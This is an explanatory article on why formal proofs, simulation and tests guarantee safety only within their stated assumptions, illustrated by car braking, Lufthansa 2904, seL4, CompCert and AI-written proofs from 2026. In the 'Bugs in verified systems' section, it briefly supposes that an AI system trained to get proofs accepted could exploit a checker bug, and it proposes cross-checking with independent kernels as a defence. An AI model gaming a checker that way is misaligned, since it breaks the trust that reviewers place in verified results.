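# Limits of formal verification, simulation and testing when the world departs from the model

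## What a check proves, and what it assumes about the world

Formal verification, simulation and testing are the main ways engineers gather evidence that a system is safe before people depend on it. The system may be an operating system, a car's braking controller, a robot, or an AI model (a trained neural network, such as a language model). Each kind of check shows how the system behaves under conditions that the engineers either wrote down or happened to sample. The world where people use the system may differ from those conditions, and the check alone cannot show whether it does.

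Anyone who makes or judges a safety claim has to consider both verification and validation. *Verification* is checking whether the system meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, within an *environment model*, a mathematical or computational description of its surroundings. *Validation* is checking whether the specification and the environment model match the world well enough for the intended use. A team can do the verification perfectly and still get the validation badly wrong.

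### Proof, simulation and testing

To prove a system safe, engineers describe both the system and its surroundings in mathematical statements and derive the specification from them by logic, usually with a computer program to check each step. The result covers every case that the environment model allows, even infinitely many. It also leans on a *trusted base*, meaning everything the proof relies on without proving it: the hardware, the proof checker, the stated assumptions. Participants in a National Science Foundation workshop, reporting in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), added two practical complaints. Formal verification scales badly to large systems, and it often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. (Try writing the equation for "there is a pedestrian in this image".)

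A simulator is an executable model of the environment. Engineers connect the system to it and run scenarios, including crashes that nobody would stage with real people. They learn how the system behaves in the scenarios they ran, under the physics programmed into the simulator.

Testing runs the actual system in real conditions or on data recorded from them. A car tested on a wet road meets real water, so nobody has to model it. But tests are only a sample, and failure-free tests lower the bound on a failure rate only slowly. The workshop's participants noted that neither testing nor simulation gives formal guarantees, that both lack good measures of coverage, and that the cases tried may have little relevance to deployment.

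A *distribution* describes how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose a team tests a car on 1,000 emergency stops, 10 of them on wet asphalt, and it fails on exactly those 10, a failure rate of 1 per cent. In a rainy city where 30 per cent of emergency stops happen in the wet, the same car fails on 30 per cent of them. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between how often situations occur in testing and in use. A situation is *out-of-distribution* if its kind is absent from, or very rare in, the data or tests that engineers used to build the system or its environment model. Snow is an example here, because it never came up in the tests. The *domain of the claim* is the set of conditions in which the system is claimed to be safe. Whoever writes the claim chooses that domain, and may choose it badly.

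### A car that provably stops

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its controller reacts to an obstacle in 0.5 s, and its brakes then slow it by 8 m/s every second. During the reaction time the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. A car braking from speed *v* at constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 400/16 = 25 m. The car therefore stops within 35 m. This is a simple theorem. If the car starts with 40 m of clear road, it has 5 m to spare.

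Now it rains, and the tyres can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 50 m and the total becomes 60 m. With an obstacle 40 m away, the car travels 10 m before the brakes act and has 30 m left to brake. The square of its speed at impact is 400 − 2 × 4 × 30 = 160, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h.

The theorem is still true: *if* the speed is at most 20 m/s, the reaction takes at most 0.5 s and the deceleration is at least 8 m/s², *then* the car stops within 35 m. Rain made one of these conditions false, so the theorem did not guarantee that the car would stop within that distance. An auditor could not find the reason for the crash by rechecking the proof.

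The obvious repair is to assume less about the brakes.

| Deceleration assumed | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Roads on which the assumption holds in this example |
|---|---|---|
| at least 8 m/s² | 35 m | dry |
| at least 4 m/s² | 60 m | dry, and wet with sound tyres |
| at least 3 m/s² | about 77 m | dry and wet, with some margin for wear |
| at least 1 m/s² | 210 m | some icy roads too |

Assuming braking of only 3 m/s² makes the theorem cover more road conditions, but it also requires a longer gap. At 20 m/s, the gap is 77 m, or nearly four seconds of clear road, which other drivers in city traffic will tend to fill. Slowing down also works, since a car at 16 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in exactly 40 m. The wider theorem still excludes ice. If ice allows only 1 m/s², a car that keeps its 77 m gap reaches the obstacle at about 16 m/s, faster than in the wet-road crash above.

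Friction is the most obvious assumption, but the calculation also assumes a level road, an accurate speedometer and a stationary obstacle. It also starts from the moment the controller receives the signal that there is an obstacle. If the sensors detect the obstacle a second late, the car needs another 20 m, regardless of tyre grip.

### Facts about the world as premises

In the 1990s the software-engineering researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a scheme that makes such premises explicit by separating three kinds of statement. The *requirement* (R) describes what people want to be true in the world, for example that the car does not hit anything. The *machine's specification* (S) describes only what happens at the boundary between the machine and the world, for example that the controller commands full braking within 0.5 s of an obstacle signal. *Facts about the world* (W)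 hold or fail regardless of what the software does, such as that full braking yields a deceleration of at least 8 m/s² and that an obstacle signal arrives whenever an obstacle is 40 m ahead. The argument for safety is complete only if W and S together imply R. Verifying the software establishes S, but establishing W requires separate evidence from the world itself.

John McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made much the same distinction in a draft titled *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. He imagined a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, detects when a runway is clear, and tells pilots to land, slow down or follow another aircraft. One specification relates these inputs to these outputs, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. Another requires that the aeroplanes land safely.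 This also depends on the sensors locating the aircraft correctly, the radio working, the pilots obeying, the aeroplanes functioning, and no aeroplane flying around outside the system. Given a mathematical theory of all this, one could prove that a program meeting its input-output specification also brings the aircraft down safely. That proof would be only as good as the theory, including its assumptions about how pilots behave.

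### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. One of its 64 passengers and one of its six crew died. Details of the braking logic come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

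An A320 slows on the runway using ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Fully deployed spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's logic permitted full deployment only on the ground. No sensor detects directly whether the aircraft is on the ground, so the designers relied on substitutes. The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides turned faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes followed a separate rule that compared wheel speed with a computed reference.

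In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement R is that the crew can use spoilers and reversers whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and never in flight. The specification S is the logic just described. The assumption about the world, W, that connects them is roughly that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both main gears, or at least has its wheels spinning, and that neither is true of an aircraft in the air.

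At Warsaw, the half of W about the runway did not hold. A storm front was crossing the airfield. The crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind had meanwhile shifted behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind component was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right gear touched first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The aircraft was moving fast enough that the wings still carried much of its weight, and the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Wheel speed did not trigger the spoilers in the meantime, presumably because wheels that skim over water or barely touch it spin up slowly; the commission thought the tyres had probably been aquaplaning from the start. The pilots had set the reverser levers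 to full five seconds before the left gear made contact, but they could not override the lock.

The spoilers and reversers then deployed. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The commission's narrative attributes that delay to the 72-knot wheel-speed threshold, but according to its own description of the system, the brakes don't depend on that threshold. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. As far as the investigators could tell, it was serviceable, so S held throughout even though R failed.

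The recorded deceleration was close to what the operating manual implied, so poor friction on the wet runway does not fully explain the overrun. For a wet runway with a 10-knot tailwind, the manual's landing distance implied an average of about 2.2 m/s². The flight recorder showed an average of 2.1 m/s², falling from 2.6 early in the rollout to 1.4 near the end. The manual's figure leaves out reverse thrust, so the tyres gripped less well than the near match suggests, but the commission found the basic difference in the ground speed at touchdown and the point where the aircraft came fully down. It estimated that the aircraft was about 310 m short of the runway it needed. By a rough calculation, a steady 2.1 m/s² from first contact, at a ground speed of 170 knots (87.5 m/s), would have stopped the aircraft in about 1,820 m of the 2,030 m remaining. Two seconds for the devices to deploy would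 have used up most of the difference, so the nine-second delay left too little runway to stop.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since a go-around was still possible, and added that the braking design and gaps in the manual had affected what the crew did. The manual, too, covered only a limited range of conditions. It gave no landing distances for tailwinds above 10 knots, and no method for correcting landing distances when pilots added 20 knots for windshear. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would weaken the other half of R, which forbids deployment in flight, and it's not obvious how to balance the two halves.

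### The argument over "correct" programs

Computer scientists and philosophers had argued over this gap for years before Warsaw. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in both fields, presented *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to a meeting of physicians on accidental nuclear war. The paper opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large force of Soviet missiles on its way. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. People at an informal conference judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counterattack.

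Smith thought a proof of correctness would not have helped. He distinguished the program, the model of the world on which it is based (the environment model), and the world itself. A proof connects the program to a specification, and both are based on the same environment model. Since the designers had not thought of the moon, the specification would have omitted it too. Smith proposed that computer scientists call such results "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because they show that two formal descriptions agree.

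Smith gave a simple example of how a program can match its specification and still be of little use. Suppose the specification says that the program takes a number C and returns A and B with A × B = C. A program proven to do this could take 14 and return 1 and 14, because the specification doesn't exclude the trivial answer. If 1 is excluded, the program could still return −1 and −14. Smith granted that trying to write a proof often exposes such muddles. But it does so by making people look hard at what they wrote down, so it would not have exposed an omission like the moon, which early-warning radar mistook for missiles.

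Smith extended the point to simulation, which in his view tests only the link between a program and the model of its environment. Taken literally, this is too strong when engineers have compared the simulator with recorded events, but the evidence about the world then comes from that comparison.

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping charge. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and so open to deductive proof, from programs, which have causal effects in a physical machine. Verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was, he concluded, "not even a theoretical possibility". The article drew a storm of letters, some of them aimed at the editor for printing it. The logician Jon Barwise set out the positions the following year. In the version that Barwise (1989),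 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, took from one group of critics, and that Fetzer accepted with a proviso, the argument runs:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee the performance of a program by mathematics.
2. Mathematics can do this for algorithms, which no machine executes, but not for programs, which machines do execute.
3. Seeking guarantees that nobody can have brings little gain and may do much harm.

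Fetzer's proviso was that the first step describes what advocates of verification themselves believed, whether or not they said so. Some advocates, including C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, had given him reason to think so. Hoare wrote in 1969 that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Barwise quoted the sentence too, and in 1990 the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that the quotation omitted Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring the phrase didn't settle the dispute, because Fetzer was right if "environment" means a computer's physical surroundings, and Hoare was right if it means a mathematical description of them.

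The replies mostly disputed the second step. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that if one describes a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining gap between a physical gate and the Boolean function that represents it is too small to matter, and that emphasizing it amounts to denying that physics can use mathematics. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought both sides had overreached. They wrote that a proof rules out certain kinds of error and so gives people evidence that a program will run correctly, but that Fetzer had treated it as an explanation of why the program must run correctly.

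Barwise diagnosed a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people mistake a mathematical model for the thing it describes. Once the two are kept apart, a theorem about a computer has the same standing as a theorem about a satellite's orbit. It is certain about the mathematics, and it applies to the object insofar as the mathematics fits. An applied mathematician would naturally conclude that Fetzer's argument then leaves no special problem about computers. Barwise took roughly this view, on the grounds that computers are unusually easy to model well because people built them. He thought Fetzer's worry applied better to showing that a computer *system* does its job in the world, which is a different task from proving that a program computes an algorithm. That task requires a reliable model of the surroundings and the users, and he wrote that modelling the computer is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

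The claims that survived the debate were narrower than either side's opening position. Bevier and his colleagues, Dobson and Randell, and Barwise did not claim that a proof absolutely guarantees how a physical machine will behave, and Fetzer's impossibility argument does not show that proofs are useless as evidence. In a newsgroup discussion, Fetzer and Martin (1990) agreed almost completely on the substance of the debate, and Fetzer ended his summary with how much confidence a given use requires and the need to test. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who had co-signed one of the letters against Fetzer, held in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification allows us to abandon testing.

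The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, still test it. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test code the proof assumes to be correct, configurations it leaves out, whether the interface is the one people intended, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. Bugs do turn up in proven software, in what the proof doesn't cover. Yet testing can't replace proof. A driver who has spent an hour in a car can guess how it will climb a hill, but Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

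### Writing the claim down

The useful response in practice is to write out the claim with each premise on its own line, so that a reader can ask for the evidence behind each one. Two tools from the car industry help with this.

The *operational design domain* is the industry's term for the conditions under which a driving system is meant to work, including road types, speeds, weather, light and traffic. A designer would use it to state where a claim applies. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, classifies scenarios by whether anyone has identified them (known or unknown) and whether the system handles them acceptably (safe or unsafe). Before anybody considers rain, the braking car's wet-road crash is unknown and unsafe. A test on wet asphalt makes it known and unsafe, and lengthening the gap to 77 m then makes it known and safe.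 Nobody can list the scenarios that remain unknown and unsafe, because identifying one makes it known, so a claim needs some account of how hard people searched for them.

With these to hand, the procedure is short:

1. State the property in terms of the world. "The car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle" will do. "The controller issues the brake command on time" is a specification for the machine.
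2. State the domain in terms that someone can check on the day. "Level, divided roads, dry or wet, above 5 °C, at up to 20 m/s" is checkable, and "normal conditions" is not.
3. List the assumptions that carry the argument from the machine to the property, with their numbers.
4. Beside each assumption put the evidence for it and what would make it false.
5. Name what the claim excludes, and say what the system or its operator does on meeting it.

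For the car with the longer gap, the third and fourth steps might come out like this:

| Assumption | Evidence to ask for | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes give at least 3 m/s² | Braking trials on wet asphalt with tyres at the wear limit | Ice, packed snow, spilled oil |
| Braking starts within 0.5 s of detection | Logged delays under full computing load, worst case included | An overloaded processor, a slow brake actuator |
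| Sensors detect an obstacle at 77 m | Detection distances by object, light and weather | Fog, a bend, a dark object at night |
| Speed is at most 20 m/s | A calibrated speed sensor and a limiter | Tyres of the wrong size |
| The obstacle stands still | A map that confines the car to divided roads | A driver going the wrong way |

The last row shows why it helps to write down even dull assumptions. Braking at 3 m/s², the car takes about 7.2 s to stop, and an oncoming car at 20 m/s covers 143 m in that time. So the gap needed grows from 77 m to about 220 m, which is probably farther than the sensors reach.

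People skip the fifth step. The claim above excludes ice, but the car may still encounter it. Someone has to decide whether the car will not start below 5 °C, slows to a crawl, or hands over to a driver. Each option needs its own evidence; for example, a thermometer in the bumper does not measure the road surface. People also need to reread the exclusions whenever they move a component to a new setting. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 while using software from its predecessor, which relied on an assumption about the flight path that had been true of the old rocket.

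## Reading a machine-checked proof of software

Premises are easiest to list when a computer has checked the argument, because the whole argument then exists as text. People write such arguments in a *proof assistant*, a program for writing definitions, stating theorems and building proofs, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. Each has a fairly small proof checker at its core, called the kernel. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote it.

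But a kernel will accept a valid proof even if it assumes a computer unlike the one that runs the program. Binary search, for example, looks for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. If *lo* and *hi* mark the ends of the part still being searched, the program computes the middle as (*lo* + *hi*)/2, and it is easy to prove that the result lies between *lo* and *hi*. But a program that stores whole numbers in 32 bits usually can't represent anything above 2,147,483,647. With *lo* = 1,500,000,000 and *hi* = 2,000,000,000, the sum should be 3,500,000,000, but it wraps round to −794,967,296, and the "middle" comes out at −397,483,648. The program then looks for an entry far before the start of the list. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained this bug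 for about nine years. Jon Bentley's proof of a version in a well-known textbook missed the same bug because it was about whole numbers, which have no upper limit.

### The trusted base, part by part

The trusted base of a software proof usually has six parts, and a mistake in any of them can make a binary search go wrong even though it was proved correct.

| Part | What has to be right | How it could spoil the binary search |
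|---|---|---|
| Specification | It demands everything that users need | It demands only that any position returned holds the number, so a program that always answers "not found" passes |
| Semantics of the language or machine | The mathematical description of each operation matches the real one | It treats integers as unlimited |
| Checker | The kernel accepts only valid steps, from harmless axioms | A kernel bug lets a false step through |
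| Compiler | Machine instructions do what the source code means | An optimization removes a check that the program needs |
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as described | A memory chip flips a bit |
| Unverified code around the verified part | It supplies what the proof assumes | The calling program passes an unsorted list |

Engineers can shorten this list, although the hardware row always remains. They can use CompCert, a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the compiled program behaves like its source. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Or they can prove their theorem about the *binary*, the file of machine instructions that the computer executes. That proof would fail if the compiler made a harmful mistake.

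Some organisations publish the list themselves. The Ethereum Foundation did so for a Lean proof about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its list includes the description of the processor, the tools that translate that description and SP1's code into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms or hypotheses. Where nobody has published such a list, a reader can reconstruct most of it by asking these questions in order:

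1. What property did the team prove? "Never crashes", "keeps messages secret" and "returns the right answer" are very different claims.
2. What did they prove it about: a design, a hand-written model of the code, the source code or the binary? Do users run that same thing?
3. Which inputs and settings does the theorem cover?
4. What is the most useless program that would satisfy it?
5. What does the proof assume about the processor, the operating system, the network and any attacker?
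6. Which checker accepted the proof, from which axioms, and did anyone run a second checker?
7. Which code around the verified part did nobody verify?
8. Who read the specification, and did they check that it rejects programs known to be bad?
9. What did the team change, or give up on, to get the proof through?

The second question catches people out. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, proved in Rocq that a set of balance checks keeps users able to pay their fees. The proof was about a model of the checks, and only later did the company prove that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. (The modelling was still worth doing early, since it exposed a design bug before anyone had written the code.)

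The link between proof and running code is still partly informal in FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving cryptographically that a particular language model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team doesn't guarantee that the three match. A theorem covers a slow verifier written in Lean, but the one in daily use is a fast verifier written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that they match, but this evidence comes from testing rather than a theorem.

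A proof from the security company Zellic is a concrete example for the fourth question. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a theorem about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Under the theorem, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. Leip acknowledges that the theorem also permits a run to get stuck or crash in the start-up code, before the main function, provided it does nothing forbidden before then. A program that always crashed at start-up would therefore satisfy the theorem, but running the real program once is enough to rule this out.

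### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a way to avoid the years of expert effort that such proofs used to take. The AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks.

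The team started from existing *fuzz tests*. A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continually for open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes a string of bytes to part of a library, such as a function that decompresses files. A fuzzer that runs a million inputs per second tries about 3 × 10¹³ in a year, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

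A proof can cover all of them. The team turned the tests into statements of this form, where *B* is the compiled program and *M* is the modelled computer:

*For every input d under 64 MB, running B on d in M ends in a normal exit.*

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that a normal exit here means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data) and no failed assertion. Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The model includes a RISC-V processor, a fixed memory limit and a description of how Linux behaves. Each program runs a single thread and is *statically linked*, meaning its file contains all the library code it needs.

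Reports of the proofs' length differ. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, put it at 180 million lines, while the software researcher Alperen Keles wrote of a billion. The difference hardly affects the claim, because no human would read proofs of either length.

The property is much weaker than correctness. A decompressor that returned the wrong file and then exited normally would pass, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion that caught it. The theorem also does not cover functions that the entry points never call, inputs of 64 MB or more, or faults that arise only when several threads run at once. According to Anthropic, as RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports, verified software is not free of all bugs, and each guarantee applies only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof.

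Most users also run a different binary. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that people mostly run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, dynamically linked against glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proofs used musl, a simpler C library. Even the routine that compares two pieces of text has only 14 instructions, four of them jumps, in musl compiled for RISC-V, but 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps, in the version that glibc selects for the processor Zellic used. A proof about the musl binary doesn't guarantee anything about the program on a user's laptop, but it is still decent evidence about the library's source code, since many mistakes in the source would show up on any processor.

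The bugs that turned up may matter more to users than the theorems do, because a patch to the source helps on every processor. RBC-Ukraine, relaying another outlet's report, put their number in the hundreds and gave examples:

- a counter that dropped below zero and could cause a write outside its permitted range during decompression;
- a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory;
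- an out-of-range read that depended on the order of operations on files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files;
- a logic error that let someone get around a restriction on loading files.

Fuzzing likely missed the image-decoder fault because fuzzers keep inputs small to get through more of them. It is less clear how the file-loading error was found. A program can load a forbidden file and exit normally, so a no-crash theorem would not exclude the error. Either the test contained a suitable assertion or, more likely, Claude noticed the problem while working through the code.

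Claude patched bugs and then wrote new proofs for the changed programs, so some of the theorems hold only for the patched versions, not for older copies people may still be using. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, specifications for targets it could not prove, and trusted components it had not released before, and that it invited others to check them. The failed targets matter because the headline figure of 239 entry points counts only those for which the method worked, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on another library.

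### Signal's encryption

A month later, Google DeepMind published a proof of a claim that is harder to state. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, used Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the private messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the properties are confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain kinds of compromise. They concern PQXDH, the procedure by which two people first agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation so that someone who steals one can read only a little of it. The proof covers a Linux binary for 64-bit Arm processors. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that this binary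 is a harness, a small program built around parts of Signal's library to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. The proof therefore does not cover the rest of the library or the phone app that people use.

The team assumed that the low-level cryptographic functions have certain properties, such as that a cipher hides its contents from anyone without the key, and derived the security of the protocol from those assumptions. Cryptographers nearly always work this way, because nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher is unbreakable. PQXDH's specification claims lasting confidentiality against future quantum computers, but authentication still rests on a classical assumption. Changing the keys also won't help someone whose phone an attacker still controls.

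Libnanews reports that about 6.5 million lines of proof depend on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. Kohli and Chaudhuri's own summary gives "over three million" lines, while *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, in Tom's Hardware, divides the larger figure into 1.2 million for the protocol and 5.3 million for the binary. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines, and about thirty years to read the proof. The main attraction of a proof checker is that the reviewer can skip the proof, though six weeks of reading dense definitions is still a lot to ask of anyone.

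The researchers also tested the specification by putting two long-fixed defects back into the code, and the altered versions violated the required properties. A specification that was too weak might have let the defective code through. The test shows that the theorem is sensitive to two known mistakes, but not whether it would be sensitive to a kind of mistake nobody has thought of. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reported that the team found no new vulnerabilities in the verified parts.

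Verified systems have a very good record, but Tom's Hardware overstated it by calling CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4 practically bulletproof. The site also took the result to mean that "Signal is safe".

### Bugs in verified systems

Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) published the best-known search for compiler bugs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their program, Csmith, generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. All the versions should print the same output, so a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

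Yang and his colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not then cover. One of them made a comparison involving −1 come out false when it should have been true. Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the limit on a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768, so CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The assembler, the tool that turns instructions into their final binary form, rejected the result. They found no wrong-code errors in the verified optimizing passes after about six years of processor time, although all the other compilers had bugs in their optimizing passes. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end.

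For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the operating system and the network. Chapar's proof, for example, relied on the assumption that the network never delivers a message twice, but the connecting layer used a network protocol that allows duplicates. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the teams had proved correct. Because most of the bugs were where verified and unverified code meet, Fonseca and his colleagues built tests for that boundary, which could detect 13 of the 16.

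The same pattern appeared in 2026 with Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a common compression format. After 105 million runs, the fuzzing had uncovered a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in Lean's runtime. The runtime is the support code beneath every compiled Lean program, and the zlib proof did not cover it.

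Checkers have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. Such bugs could become more troublesome as AI systems write most proofs, since a system trained to get proofs accepted may stumble on a flaw in the kernel and exploit it. One defence is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to all have the same bug.

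The security proof for the Wi-Fi handshake held, but users were still exposed. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could block the phone's last reply, so that the access point sent its previous message again. The phone then installed the same key a second time and reset its packet counter. Wi-Fi encryption uses the key and the counter to generate a stream of bits, which it adds to the message. The same key and counter produce the same stream, so if an attacker combines two packets encrypted with it, the stream cancels out and leaves a combination of the two original messages that is often easy to separate. The attacker never learns the key, so both proven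 properties still hold, but the proof did not cover when or how often a device installs the key.

For seL4, the gap was in the hardware. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit modern processors' practice of running instructions ahead of time and discarding the results they don't need. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a hostile program can recover secrets by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. seL4's proofs describe a processor that executes one instruction after another, without modelling how long each takes. The developers had listed correct hardware among their assumptions and had excluded timing from their confidentiality theorem, so the attacks did not refute their claims. But an operator who relied on seL4 to keep two programs' secrets apart on an affected processor still needed extra protection.

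Optimists about verification point out that nearly all these bugs lay outside the proved parts. I wouldn't—

since it is partly true by definition—make too much of the location alone. If the checker works, the proved part cannot violate its specification, so any bug has to be somewhere else. The better evidence is how little was left over. Yang and his colleagues gave every compiler the same treatment, and a whole class of bugs that the others had was missing from CompCert. Fonseca's team had no such comparison, but the faults they found were concentrated in a small part of the code, where testers can look for them.

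### The specification as the bottleneck

seL4 and CompCert each took experts years of work. DeepMind's Signal project took four weeks. When proofs become this cheap, people spend most of their effort on deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, made this point about an Anthropic engineer, Boris Cherny, who had Claude formalize a software toolkit in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They thought the bugs were real and the method excellent for finding them. They also thought that such a run does not yet answer whether the code is correct, because the AI model chose the specification as well as the proof.

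Anthropic published a test that gives some idea of how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the design. The researchers took 21 known logic bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, from the SQLite database, an image library and two compression tools. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often an unwritten one. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched source code and counted a bug as found if the model submitted an input on which the patched and unpatched programs behaved differently. The model had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 inputs per run. In one setting it had to infer the rule from the code, and in the other the researchers supplied the rule.

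| Method | Bugs found, rule inferred | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs (arguing that the code obeys the rule, with no proof checker) | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing with an AI model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (running the code on symbols in place of values) | 0 | 2 confirmed, 13 spotted in the source |

When the AI model was given the rule, its informal proofs found all 21 bugs, up from 8. Memory of old bug reports is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the same model was used in both settings. But the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke, which they knew only because the bug had already been found. An engineer writing a specification in advance has to think of that rule among hundreds of others, so the improvement probably overstates what an ordinary specification would achieve. AI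 models are also getting better at inferring rules. In code review without the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, although the newer models also recalled most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, drew a sharp conclusion from the new abundance of proofs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A test that finds a bug makes a claim of existence: here is an input on which the program fails. Anyone can run it and see.
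2. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, and a mistake in the definitions, the machine description or the checker can bring the whole claim down.
3. The proof itself needs no outside review, because the checker does that. The definitions do need it, and they are hard to review.
4. Readers used to rely on peer review and on the reputation of experts who had spent years on a proof. AI has multiplied the number of "verified" programs, by Keles's guess perhaps a thousandfold, and that kind of scrutiny can't keep up.

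He would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people say which properties they verified, and of what. He is optimistic about verification, particularly for components with clear rules, such as databases, but much less so for user interfaces. He compares a user interface to a car seat, because there are guidelines for a good one but no formula. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, made the related point that designers cannot anticipate everything that happens once real people use an application.

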